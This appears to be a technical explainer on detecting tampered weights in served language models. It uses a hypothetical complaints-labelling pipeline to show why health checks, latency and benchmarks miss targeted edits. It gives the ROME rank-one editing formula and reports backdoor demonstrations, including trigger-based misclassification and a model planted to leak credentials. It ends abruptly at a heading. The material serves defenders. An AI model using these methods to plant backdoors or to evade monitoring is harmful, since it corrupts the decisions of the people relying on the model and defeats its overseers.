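# Detecting tampered weights in deployed language models when infrastructure monitoring reports no fault

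## How a language model is served and where its weights can be altered

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of them. Weight tampering is an unauthorised change to those numbers, either in a stored file or in the memory of the machine that runs the model. A tampered model can still load, accept requests and return fluent replies, even when some of those replies are wrong.

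In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated such a change on a computing platform from the chip company NVIDIA. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the researchers altered a model's weights remotely and greatly raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The attack generally requires network access to a server's management hardware and works only when certain security settings are off, so an operator's exposure depends heavily on configuration.

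### An example pipeline

In a hypothetical example, a consumer complaints office receives 10,000 letters a day. A language model reads each one and returns a single label, "urgent" or "routine". On an ordinary day, 400 of the letters are urgent complaints, and staff deal with those first.

Then somebody alters the model's weights. The model now labels the 40 urgent complaints that name a particular company "routine", and labels the other 9,960 letters as before. Every reply is still a valid label, so the office's software accepts them all.

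### From weight file to label

Serving a model starts with its approved weights, which are stored in a registry from which servers download models. The registry also needs to hold the model's configuration files and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units the model can process. NVIDIA signs the models in its own registry as bundles, so that a recipient can verify the weights and these other files together.

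A server then starts a container, a packaged program that runs separately from everything else on the machine. The documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, defines the package, called a container image, as a ready-to-run bundle of everything an application needs. Weights are often too large to include in the image, in which case the container downloads them from the registry when it starts.

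The program in the container then loads the weights by reading the weight file into the server's ordinary memory and copying them into the memory of a GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes the weights as staying in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, where every request reads them and normal operation never modifies them. One loaded copy may serve millions of requests, so a single alteration can affect every request that follows it. Since the weights should not change during normal operation, a write to the base weights after loading has few innocent explanations, which helps a defender.

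The letter arrives only now, at the endpoint, the network address where applications send requests to the model. The server joins the letter to a system prompt, a standing instruction that here asks for one of the two labels. The tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model then runs the tokens through all its layers, multiplying by the weights along the way, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. This computation is called a forward pass.

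Suppose the score for "urgent" is 6, the score for "routine" is 4, and all the others are low enough to ignore. To convert scores into probabilities, the server raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(urgent) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 0.88  
P(routine) = e⁴ / (e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 0.12

The log probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, here −0.13 for "urgent" and −2.13 for "routine". Values closer to zero mean greater confidence. The probability of a longer reply is a product of many small numbers, which logarithms conveniently turn into a sum.

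The server still has to choose a token, and a setting called temperature governs the choice. The server divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between candidates. At temperature 1, the model in this example would write "routine" about one time in eight. At temperature 0, the server always takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and it is the natural setting for sorting letters. At higher temperatures, the choice also depends on random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, explains that fixing the seed makes this last step deterministic, so any remaining disagreement between two runs must come from the scores.

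Finally, the office's software parses the reply. It confirms that "urgent" is on its list of labels and sends the letter to the right queue. If it keeps only the label, it throws away most of the evidence. If a change to the weights lowers the "urgent" score from 6 to 5, the label stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. If the score drops to 3.5, the model answers "routine" with a probability of 0.62. Someone who looks only at labels would see no change in the first case and a valid label in the second.

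### Where the weights can change

The stored file is the most obvious place to alter a model's weights. An intruder with write access to the registry can change it there, but it may also have been altered before the operator downloaded it. This is a particular concern with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA caution that others may modify or repackage such a model before an organisation obtains it. A small change can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The same article describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted one by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

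An adapter, a small set of weights loaded with a base model, can change the model's behaviour without altering that file. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the server adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of base weights. For a base matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, two matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in the original. Adapters let operators use one base model for several specialised jobs. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* explains that operators using the company's Dynamo serving software can load and unload adapters without restarting the processes that run the model. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, offer a similar feature but warn that it carries security risks and should not be used in production outside an "isolated, fully trusted environment". Adapters can also be tampered with before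 an operator obtains them. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) treats adapters as a supply-chain risk, and the company's researchers have developed a two-stage method for finding backdoored ones before deployment.

Even when the file on disk is clean, the software that loads a model into memory can alter its weights. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, showed this in a laboratory at Stealthium. They asked a small model the same question twice, with an identical file on disk each time, and got two answers with fundamentally different meanings. A malicious software library had changed the weights in GPU memory as the program prepared the model to answer. The demonstration is better evidence that this kind of tampering is possible than that it is easy to carry out against a large commercial service, because the model could answer only a handful of questions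 and Stealthium sells GPU monitoring.

GPU memory remains exposed after the model is loaded. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's argument that a running model also depends on the operating system, graphics drivers, firmware (the software built into hardware), memory controllers and the small processors that manage servers remotely, and that compromising any of these is an opportunity to bias the model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents Eclypsium's work with NVIDIA as a demonstration that such a compromise can affect a model while remaining undetected by traditional security controls. According to the researchers' account in Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute.

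The four places leave different traces, and a restart does not clear all of them.

| Place of change | Does the base model's stored file differ from the approved one? | Does the change survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | Yes | Yes |
| Added adapter | No, but there is an extra set of weights | Only if the server loads the adapter again |
| Loading step | No | Yes, while the faulty loading software remains |
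| GPU memory | No | No, if the server reloads a clean file |

In the last row's case, restarting the server would repair the complaints office's model, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what had happened to it.

### Changes that resemble tampering

Wrong labels on 40 letters could come from poisoned training data rather than tampering with the weights. An attacker plants misleading examples among the texts from which a model learns, and the developer unknowingly trains the fault into the model. The weights on the server are then exactly the ones the developer released, so comparing them with the approved file finds no difference. OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks, has separate entries for unverified models and malicious training data in its list for language models. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, reproduces that list in a guide for operators.

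A changed system prompt could produce the same 40 errors. Someone with access to the prompt might add a line telling the model to treat letters about the company as routine. The weights would be intact, and the evidence would be in the text of the prompt.

An authorised update changes the weights with the operator's approval, or at least its unwitting consent. CNCF gives the example of a model requested as "llama3.2:latest", which may behave differently next month. An operator who has not specified a fixed version can therefore see answers change without an intruder.

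Hardware faults are harder to classify, since they also alter weights without permission. Computers store a weight as a pattern of bits, some of which encode its exponent, which sets its order of magnitude. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. Such flips can be accidental or deliberate. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack, GPUHammer, that causes them in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card through electrical interference. The flipped bit looks the same either way, so only the cause separates a fault from tampering, and the pattern of errors is often the best clue to the cause. An accidental flip can land anywhere, so it is unlikely to make a model misfile one company's complaints and affect nothing else.

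Bugs in the serving software can also make a model produce faulty output. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at the AI company Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. Their definition of a correctly run model therefore specifies the numerical precision and sampling settings as well as the weights. A mismatch in any of these can change the output.

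### Numerical variation

Even an untampered model with fixed weights can give different outputs for the same request. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. They used temperature 0, which should have removed chance from the choice of tokens. They got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

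Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice gives 1,230, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 4s first and then 1,230 gives 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of additions inside the model. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' traffic can slightly change the numbers the model computes for a request. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores it can reverse their ranking, and in a long reply one reversal can change everything after it.

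Thinking Machines also showed that this can be avoided by using calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 replies were identical. They are slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the routines and 26 seconds with the standard software. The hardware and software must also stay the same, as Karvonen and colleagues note, but many deployments mix several kinds of GPU. In one of their tests, ordinary differences between two GPU types made a small change in sampling temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, harder to detect.

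Numerical variation therefore limits how small a change any method that compares answers can detect. In the complaints pipeline this limit is fairly low, because differences can't accumulate over a one-word reply. A few borderline letters may still change labels from one run to the next even if nobody has tampered with the weights. A check therefore needs a threshold, so that it raises an alarm only when the measured difference from the approved model exceeds the variation expected without tampering.

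AUC, short for "area under the curve", is one measure of how well a check for altered weights performs. It is the probability that the check gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered case than to a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every altered case scores above every unaltered one.

The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered cases that a check flags at a given threshold. A check with a 1% false alarm rate, run once a day on an unaltered model, would raise a false alarm three or four times a year.

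## Why health checks pass when the answers are wrong

The day after somebody alters the complaints office's model, the monitoring dashboard looks the same as it did the day before. The container is running, the endpoint replies in its usual time, and the office's software has accepted 10,000 valid labels. These readings are all accurate, but none of them depends on whether the labels are right.

The table shows how the usual signals respond to a targeted edit, a weight change meant to alter answers on one subject without affecting others.

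| Signal | What it measures | Why it stays normal after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | Whether the container responds | The program is still running |
| Readiness check | Whether the container can accept requests | The model has loaded and accepts them |
| vLLM's health route | Whether the part of the program that runs the model is alive | Altered weights rarely crash it |
| Latency | Time taken to reply | Each token needs the same amount of computation |
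| Throughput | Requests or tokens processed per second | Each token needs the same amount of computation |
| Error rate | Share of requests that fail | A wrong label still counts as a completed request |
| GPU memory | Amount of memory in use | The new numbers take up as much space as the old ones |
| GPU utilisation | Share of time the GPU's circuits are busy | The GPU does the same multiplications on different numbers |
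| Output-format validation | Whether the reply is an allowed label | "Routine" is an allowed label |

### What health checks and error counts test

A health check automatically tests whether a service is running and responding. In Kubernetes, a program called the kubelet runs these checks on each machine. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* explains that a failed liveness check leads to a restart, while a failed readiness check stops traffic to the container. By default, the kubelet checks every 10 seconds and acts after three failures in a row. At that rate, the office's container would pass 8,640 liveness checks on a day when it misfiled 40 letters.

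In Kubernetes, an HTTP health check passes if the reply has a status code from 200 to 399, whatever else the reply contains. A TCP check only requires the container's network port to be open, and passes even if the container closes the connection immediately. If the operator has configured no check, Kubernetes treats the container as healthy.

Operators can also have Kubernetes run their own command inside the container. In principle, that command could send the model a letter with a known label and fail if the answer is wrong. If it ran as a liveness check, though, Kubernetes would restart the container after three wrong answers, which would erase the evidence of any tampering in GPU memory. It is better to run monitors that sample answers separately and have them alert a person.

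vLLM has its own health route, an address that reports the server's status. In the source code that vLLM publishes, the route returns code 503 if the engine, the part of the program that runs the model, has died. Otherwise it returns 200. It sends the model no prompt. It can even return 200 when the model is unable to answer anything: according to vLLM's *Online Serving*, this happens while the engine is asleep or after an operator has prepared it for a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. The check was once weaker still. In June 2025 a user of vLLM's forum reported, in *V1 Engine child process dies unnoticed; check_health() is a no-op*, that the function behind it only wrote a line to a log, so a crashed engine went unnoticed.

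Some health checks do run the model. NVIDIA's Dynamo software can send a small request to a server process that has been idle for 10 seconds, then wait 3 seconds for a reply. This feature is off by default, and NVIDIA describes the result as a report of engine progress. A tampered model would pass because it replies as promptly as the original. For LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many models, *Health Checks* recommends automatic monitoring through addresses that make no model calls. Operators test separately whether each model can serve requests.

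Error rates don't reveal the edit for a similar reason. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists a count of successfully processed requests, which includes letters given the wrong label. Format validation doesn't check whether the label is correct either. Some operators restrict the model to the allowed labels during generation, which makes a format error almost impossible with or without tampering. A daily count of each label would come closer to revealing the edit, since "urgent" falls from 400 to 360.

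### Why speed and memory use stay the same

Latency and memory use are poor signs of tampering, even though they come from the machine that does the calculation. They depend on how many weights there are and how the machine stores them, and hardly at all on the weights' values.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case: a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, running on a single GPU with short inputs. For each token it generates, the GPU has to read every weight from memory and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

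time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and b is the number of requests in the batch. B is the number of bytes the GPU can read per second, and C is the number of operations it can do per second.

Suppose the office's model has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, and its GPU can read 3.2 trillion bytes and do 800 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights takes 16 billion / 3.2 trillion seconds, or 5 milliseconds. For a batch of 50 requests, the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond. The slower step sets the time, so each token takes 5 milliseconds. If somebody changes the values of one weight, or all 8 billion, each token still takes 5 milliseconds and the weights still occupy 16 gigabytes, because neither figure depends on those values.

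This holds as long as the edit preserves the shapes of the model's tensors (the arrays that hold its weights) and their number format. Replacing the model with a version that stores each weight in 1 byte would shrink the weights to 8 gigabytes and cut reading time to 2.5 milliseconds. This broad change would shift answers to most inputs, and an attentive operator could notice the faster speed. Rounding the weights just as coarsely but storing them in the original 2-byte format would reduce the model's precision without changing its speed or size.

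The formula leaves out the effect of the numbers' values on speed. Switching a chip's circuits uses power, the amount of switching depends on the numbers being multiplied, and a GPU at its power limit has to slow down. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on training large models, cautions that the values in a matrix multiplication can affect how fast a GPU completes it. Operators therefore can't assume that speed is strictly independent of the weights. But there is little reason to expect a measurable difference from an edit that leaves the overall spread of values almost unchanged, and ordinary changes in traffic would probably hide a small one.

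Utilisation figures give no information about values either. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines them as shares of time or clock cycles, such as the share in which the matrix multiplication circuits were active. By default, NVIDIA's monitoring software takes one reading per second, each an average over an interval. The memory counters in NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* show how much memory is used and free, but not what it contains.

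Even the act of tampering would be hard to find in these figures, because the measure of memory traffic combines reads and writes. The Pillar Security and Fujitsu experiment edited 0.02% of a model's weights. The same share of the office's weights would be 3.2 megabytes, which the GPU could write to memory in about a millionth of a second. Normal operation might read all 16 gigabytes of weights 200 times per second.

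### Tampering that would show

Some edits do disturb these signals, usually because they are careless or very broad.

One sign of a corrupted weight is an invalid number in the model's calculations. If a flipped bit turns a weight into 32,768 and the model multiplies it by 3, the result exceeds 65,504, the largest finite number in half precision, and becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"), which can spread through the rest of the calculation. vLLM can count the requests in which NaNs reach the model's final scores, but this check is off by default and, according to vLLM, may slow the server down. It is most useful for catching hardware faults and clumsy edits, since an edit that uses ordinary-sized numbers should produce no NaNs.

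Much longer answers are easier to notice. Each extra token requires another pass through the model, so at 5 milliseconds per token, a 200-token answer takes a second, while a one-token label takes a few milliseconds. vLLM records the distribution of answer lengths, and an operator could set an alarm on it. The alarm would catch damage that makes a model repeat itself or fail to stop. It wouldn't catch a model that answers "routine" instead of "urgent", because both labels are one token long.

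An extra adapter leaves more specific evidence, but speed is a poor guide to it because the adapter in the earlier example adds only about 0.4% more arithmetic. vLLM's running statistics on adapter requests are more useful if the operator knows which adapters should be there. They don't help if the adapter's changes have already been merged into the base weights, because adding one matrix to another leaves its size unchanged.

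Mixture-of-experts models offer another possible sign of tampering. Some of their layers consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An edit that changed the router's choices could overload some experts and leave others idle. *Supercharging Olmo-core* measured how much such imbalance slows computation in 100 test cases that each divided the same total work differently among 16 experts. The median speed of the matrix multiplications fell from about 96% of the balanced rate in the most even cases to 89% in the most uneven. The test covered only calculation on one GPU. When experts are spread over several GPUs, an overloaded GPU can also keep the others waiting.

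An edit would have to reroute much of the traffic before anyone noticed the slowdown. If only the 40 misfiled letters took 7% longer to process, the average time per letter would rise by about 0.03%.

Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up long answers, produces a less obvious signal. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the main model accepts those that fit its own predictions. If somebody alters only the main model, the two should agree less often. vLLM counts drafted and accepted tokens, so operators can track the acceptance rate, and a sudden fall would deserve attention. Of the standard serving metrics, this rate depends most directly on what the weights compute. However, a new kind of document could also lower the rate, and 40 one-word replies would hardly change it.

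### Gray failure

Cloud engineers knew of faults that escape a system's own monitoring long before language models were in wide use. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on cases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to argue that such faults caused most of its incidents. In one of their examples, a server stops handling requests but still sends heartbeats, regular signals that it is running, so the monitoring software reports it as healthy while users get no service.

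"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" attributes the problem to differential observability, meaning that a system's users and its monitoring software have different evidence about its condition. The paper defines a gray failure as a case where at least one user (an application or a person) finds the system unhealthy while the monitor finds it healthy. If both find a fault, recovery can begin. If only the monitor does, it may be able to repair the system before users are affected. If neither does, the paper counts no failure.

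Azure's monitor missed severe network problems in some virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. Faults such as a driver bug caused these problems. The monitor received the virtual machines' heartbeats through another program on the same physical machine, so the signals never crossed the broken network connection. In one incident, a virtual machine's network traffic dropped soon after Azure moved it to another host, but the monitor kept recording it as healthy except when the user tried to restart it. Recovery in such cases had to wait until a user reported the problem.

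The complaints office has the same kind of gap. Kubernetes monitors the container and can restart it, but it doesn't check whether letters reach the right queue. The office has a gray failure once a member of staff finds an urgent complaint among the routine ones while Kubernetes still reports no fault.

Until then its position is worse, because neither the staff nor the monitoring has found anything wrong. The 2017 definition does not count this as a failure, although 40 people a day are waiting for help they should already have had. The fault may not become more noticeable with time, either. Huang and colleagues observe that gray failures tend to grow until the system stops, as when a program slowly uses up its memory, but altered weights can produce the same 40 errors every day without ever causing a crash.

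Their main remedy is to monitor several aspects of a system's health, as a doctor measures temperature and blood pressure as well as pulse. They also recommend tests that approximate what users experience, but warn that too many could burden a system that is already performing poorly. These tests matter more for tampered weights, because an operator could add dozens of measurements of speed and memory without any of them depending on the label.

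### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs at Anthropic made its Claude models give worse answers. The bugs were in the systems that directed requests to servers and selected tokens, and nobody had tampered with the weights. But as with a weight edit, the service kept running and returning answers, some of them bad.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first bug to August 5, when Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least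 one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

Another bug came from a faulty configuration introduced on August 25 on some servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier. Around the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

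Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first had trouble telling their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing bug on September 4, 30 days after the bug first appeared. On September 12, Anthropic announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes and deployed mitigations for each. The incident closed five days later.

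Besides health checks, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried changes on small groups of users first. Anthropic says the evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

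Chance variation in a benchmark score can easily hide a fault, as these invented figures show. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right. On a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong, the expected score falls by only 0.6 points. If it affects 16% of requests but makes wrong only one in ten of the answers that would have been right, the expected score falls by 1.3 points, about the same as the standard error.

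The edit at the complaints office affects 0.4% of letters, half the share that the routing bug initially affected, and all of them concern one company. A general benchmark might contain no such letters, so its score wouldn't fall. The errors are also less conspicuous than a Thai word in an English sentence. Anthropic's users could judge the answers and complain, but a person whose letter goes into the routine queue never sees the label.

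After the incident, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve its users. Where the tests run matters as much as how sensitive they are. Any test that sent its prompts straight to a correctly configured server could miss the routing bug, because the fault was in how real requests reached the servers.

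## How a small edit changes some answers and leaves the rest alone

The edit to the complaints office's model changes 40 labels and leaves 9,960 as they were. Every letter passes through the same billions of weights, but a weight matrix can be changed so that the effect on an input depends on how closely that input resembles a chosen one. Most letters barely resemble the chosen input, so their labels stay the same. Researchers developed this kind of editing to correct outdated facts in a model without retraining it.

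### A layer as a store of keys and values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. They gave 1,000 factual statements to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and added noise to its internal representation of each subject. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, and little from attention, which moves information between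 tokens.

A feed-forward layer contains a matrix W, which multiplies an input vector k to produce an output vector Wk. The input vector is a list of numbers representing the text so far. Meng and colleagues treat the input as a key and the output as the value stored under it. For example, the key might represent the Space Needle, and the value its properties, including its city. One matrix can approximately store many such pairs.

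To change a fact, ROME takes the subject's key, k∗, and makes the matrix return a new value, v∗:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ  
Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is a matrix that records which directions the keys of ordinary text tend to point in, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. This change disturbs the existing pairs less, measured by squared error, than any other change that makes the weight matrix return exactly v∗ for k∗.

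Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank 1, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers therefore determine the change to almost 16.8 million weights. The change has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter merged into the base weights.

### How much another input changes

For the chosen key, the denominator of Λ cancels and W′k∗ = v∗, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. Substituting Λ, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives:

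W′k − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

For every other input, the edit therefore shifts the layer's output by the intended change multiplied by a single number, the input's overlap with the chosen key. If the overlap is zero, the output does not change.

For example, in two dimensions, let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. Let the edited input's key be k∗ = (1, 0) and another input's key be k = (0.1, 0.995), which is almost at a right angle to k∗. The numerator is 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.995 = 0.1 and the denominator is 1, so the other input receives a tenth of the change.

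Suppose the layer's two outputs were the final scores for "urgent" and "routine", and both letters started with scores of 6 and 4. The edit moves the chosen letter to 3 and 7, which cuts its probability of "urgent" from 0.88 to 0.02. The other letter moves a tenth as far, to 5.7 and 4.3, so its probability of "urgent" falls only to 0.80 and its label stays the same. If it had started with borderline scores of 5.2 and 4.8, the same shift would have changed its label to "routine". In a real model, later layers can also amplify or dampen the change before it reaches the scores.

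Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which helps to keep an edit narrow. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so an unrelated input would receive less than 2% of the change. But the keys of real texts are not random, and many share components. C reduces the change that inputs receive through common components. Suppose that k∗ = (1, 1), and that the second component is so common in ordinary text that C has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary input of (0, 1) then receives 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the change. With the identity matrix in place of C, it would receive half.

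### Damage to related subjects

If overlap determines the side effects, they should fall mainly on subjects close to the edited one. Meng and colleagues tested this on 7,500 false facts with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Each fact came with questions about nearby subjects. For an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris, for example, a question might concern something else in Seattle. In GPT-J, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. The true answer was more probable on 83.0% of the questions about nearby subjects before the edits and on 78.9% after. In GPT-2 XL, that share fell from 78.1% to 75.4%.

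These losses are small compared with those from cruder methods. When the researchers inserted the same facts by ordinary fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples), GPT-J favoured the true answer for only 10.3% of nearby questions. An operator would have a good chance of noticing damage on that scale.

ROME did not lower GPT-2 XL's score on questions about unrelated facts, which was 24.2% before and after the edits. Meng and colleagues caution that this offers little reassurance, because a random fact is unlikely to be close to the edited one. The complaints office would be more likely to find side effects by checking letters about the company's competitors or subsidiaries than by running a general knowledge test.

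ROME's edits also change a fact in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An investigator who suspects that a particular fact was edited can ask about it in both directions and look for a contradiction.

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how the company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company published the altered model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the developer's name with one letter missing. The original and altered models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language.

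The edited model's result on a test of toxic language is good evidence that a model can pass a benchmark while giving a false answer on another subject. It is weaker evidence that the edit had no side effects, since the test has little to do with astronauts. Huynh and Hardouin, of Mithril Security, write that the model is accurate on every prompt except the target. Meng and colleagues used the same method and base model and measured a 4-point loss on nearby subjects, which is a reason to doubt this claim. Mithril Security was also developing a product for proving where models come from.

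### Why average accuracy hides the damage

Even if the complaints office tested its model on its own letters instead of an irrelevant benchmark, average accuracy would barely change. If the model labelled all 40 affected letters correctly before the edit, it now gets 40 more wrong out of 10,000, and its accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, say from 97.0% to 96.6%. That is the largest possible fall as long as the other labels stay the same. If the model was already misfiling five of the 40, the edit adds only 35 errors, and accuracy falls by 0.35 points.

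The same 40 errors look very different in smaller groups of letters.

| Letters included in the average | Number of letters | Largest possible fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All letters | 10,000 | 0.4 points |
| Urgent letters | 400 | 10 points |
| Urgent letters naming the company | 40 | 100 points |

A fall of 100 points would be obvious, but the office could calculate it only by singling out the company first. It can measure accuracy on urgent letters without doing so, as long as it has letters whose correct labels it knows.

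Side effects can even offset the edit's errors in overall accuracy. Suppose the edit also corrects 40 borderline letters from "urgent" to "routine". Overall accuracy is then the same as before, although 80 labels have changed and 40 urgent complaints are in the wrong queue.

### Answers that change only after a trigger

A backdoor can make a model's errors depend on something unrelated to the subject of the text, such as a phrase or a symbol. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and notes that such models behave normally under almost all conditions. Testing a model on a few examples is therefore a poor basis for trusting it, as the security company AISLE argues in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Help Net Security covered,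 makes a more general point: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

An attacker can add a trigger to a finished model without any training. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one language model edit the weights of three others, which had 0.8 billion to 3 billion weights and classified reviews as positive or negative. In 18 runs, at an average cost of $1.74, the edited models labelled 99.2% of positive reviews "negative" when a section sign (§) appeared at a particular place in the prompt. Without the sign, their average accuracy was 0.29 points higher than before the edit. Their average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks changed by 0.07 points, and the largest average loss on any general test was 1.7 points, on mathematical word problems.

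The edits did increase errors on strings similar to the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested strings such as two section signs in a row and recorded the largest increase for each edited model. These increases averaged 3.7 points on reviews from the website used for the edit and 6.5 points on reviews from another. They were highest, at 8.75 to 10.5 points, when the editing model had used short Yelp reviews and the researchers tested the result on longer IMDb reviews. A defender who tests on a wide variety of text therefore has a better chance of finding an edit made with a narrow sample.

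Liu and colleagues also found errors cancelling out in practice. On ordinary reviews without the trigger, edited versions of one model made 0.73 points more errors in one direction and 0.55 points fewer in the other. Overall accuracy changed by 0.09 points, although about 46 labels differed in each set of roughly 4,000 reviews. They therefore recommend reporting errors separately for each class. The complaints office would count urgent letters labelled "routine" separately from routine letters labelled "urgent".

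The number of altered weights did not predict the effect. One of the 18 runs changed only 6,144 weights, 0.0005% of the model, and another made tiny changes to nearly all the 22.5 million weights in one matrix, yet both produced a reliable trigger. The study covers only small models and a single task, so it does not show how well the same editing would work on a large model or a more complicated task.

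Other demonstrations in 2026 altered models by training them. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the altered model leaked a software project's credentials when its trigger appeared while it was running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, further trained an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples, and it then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that this training took about an hour and cost less than $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise.

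### A trigger based on length

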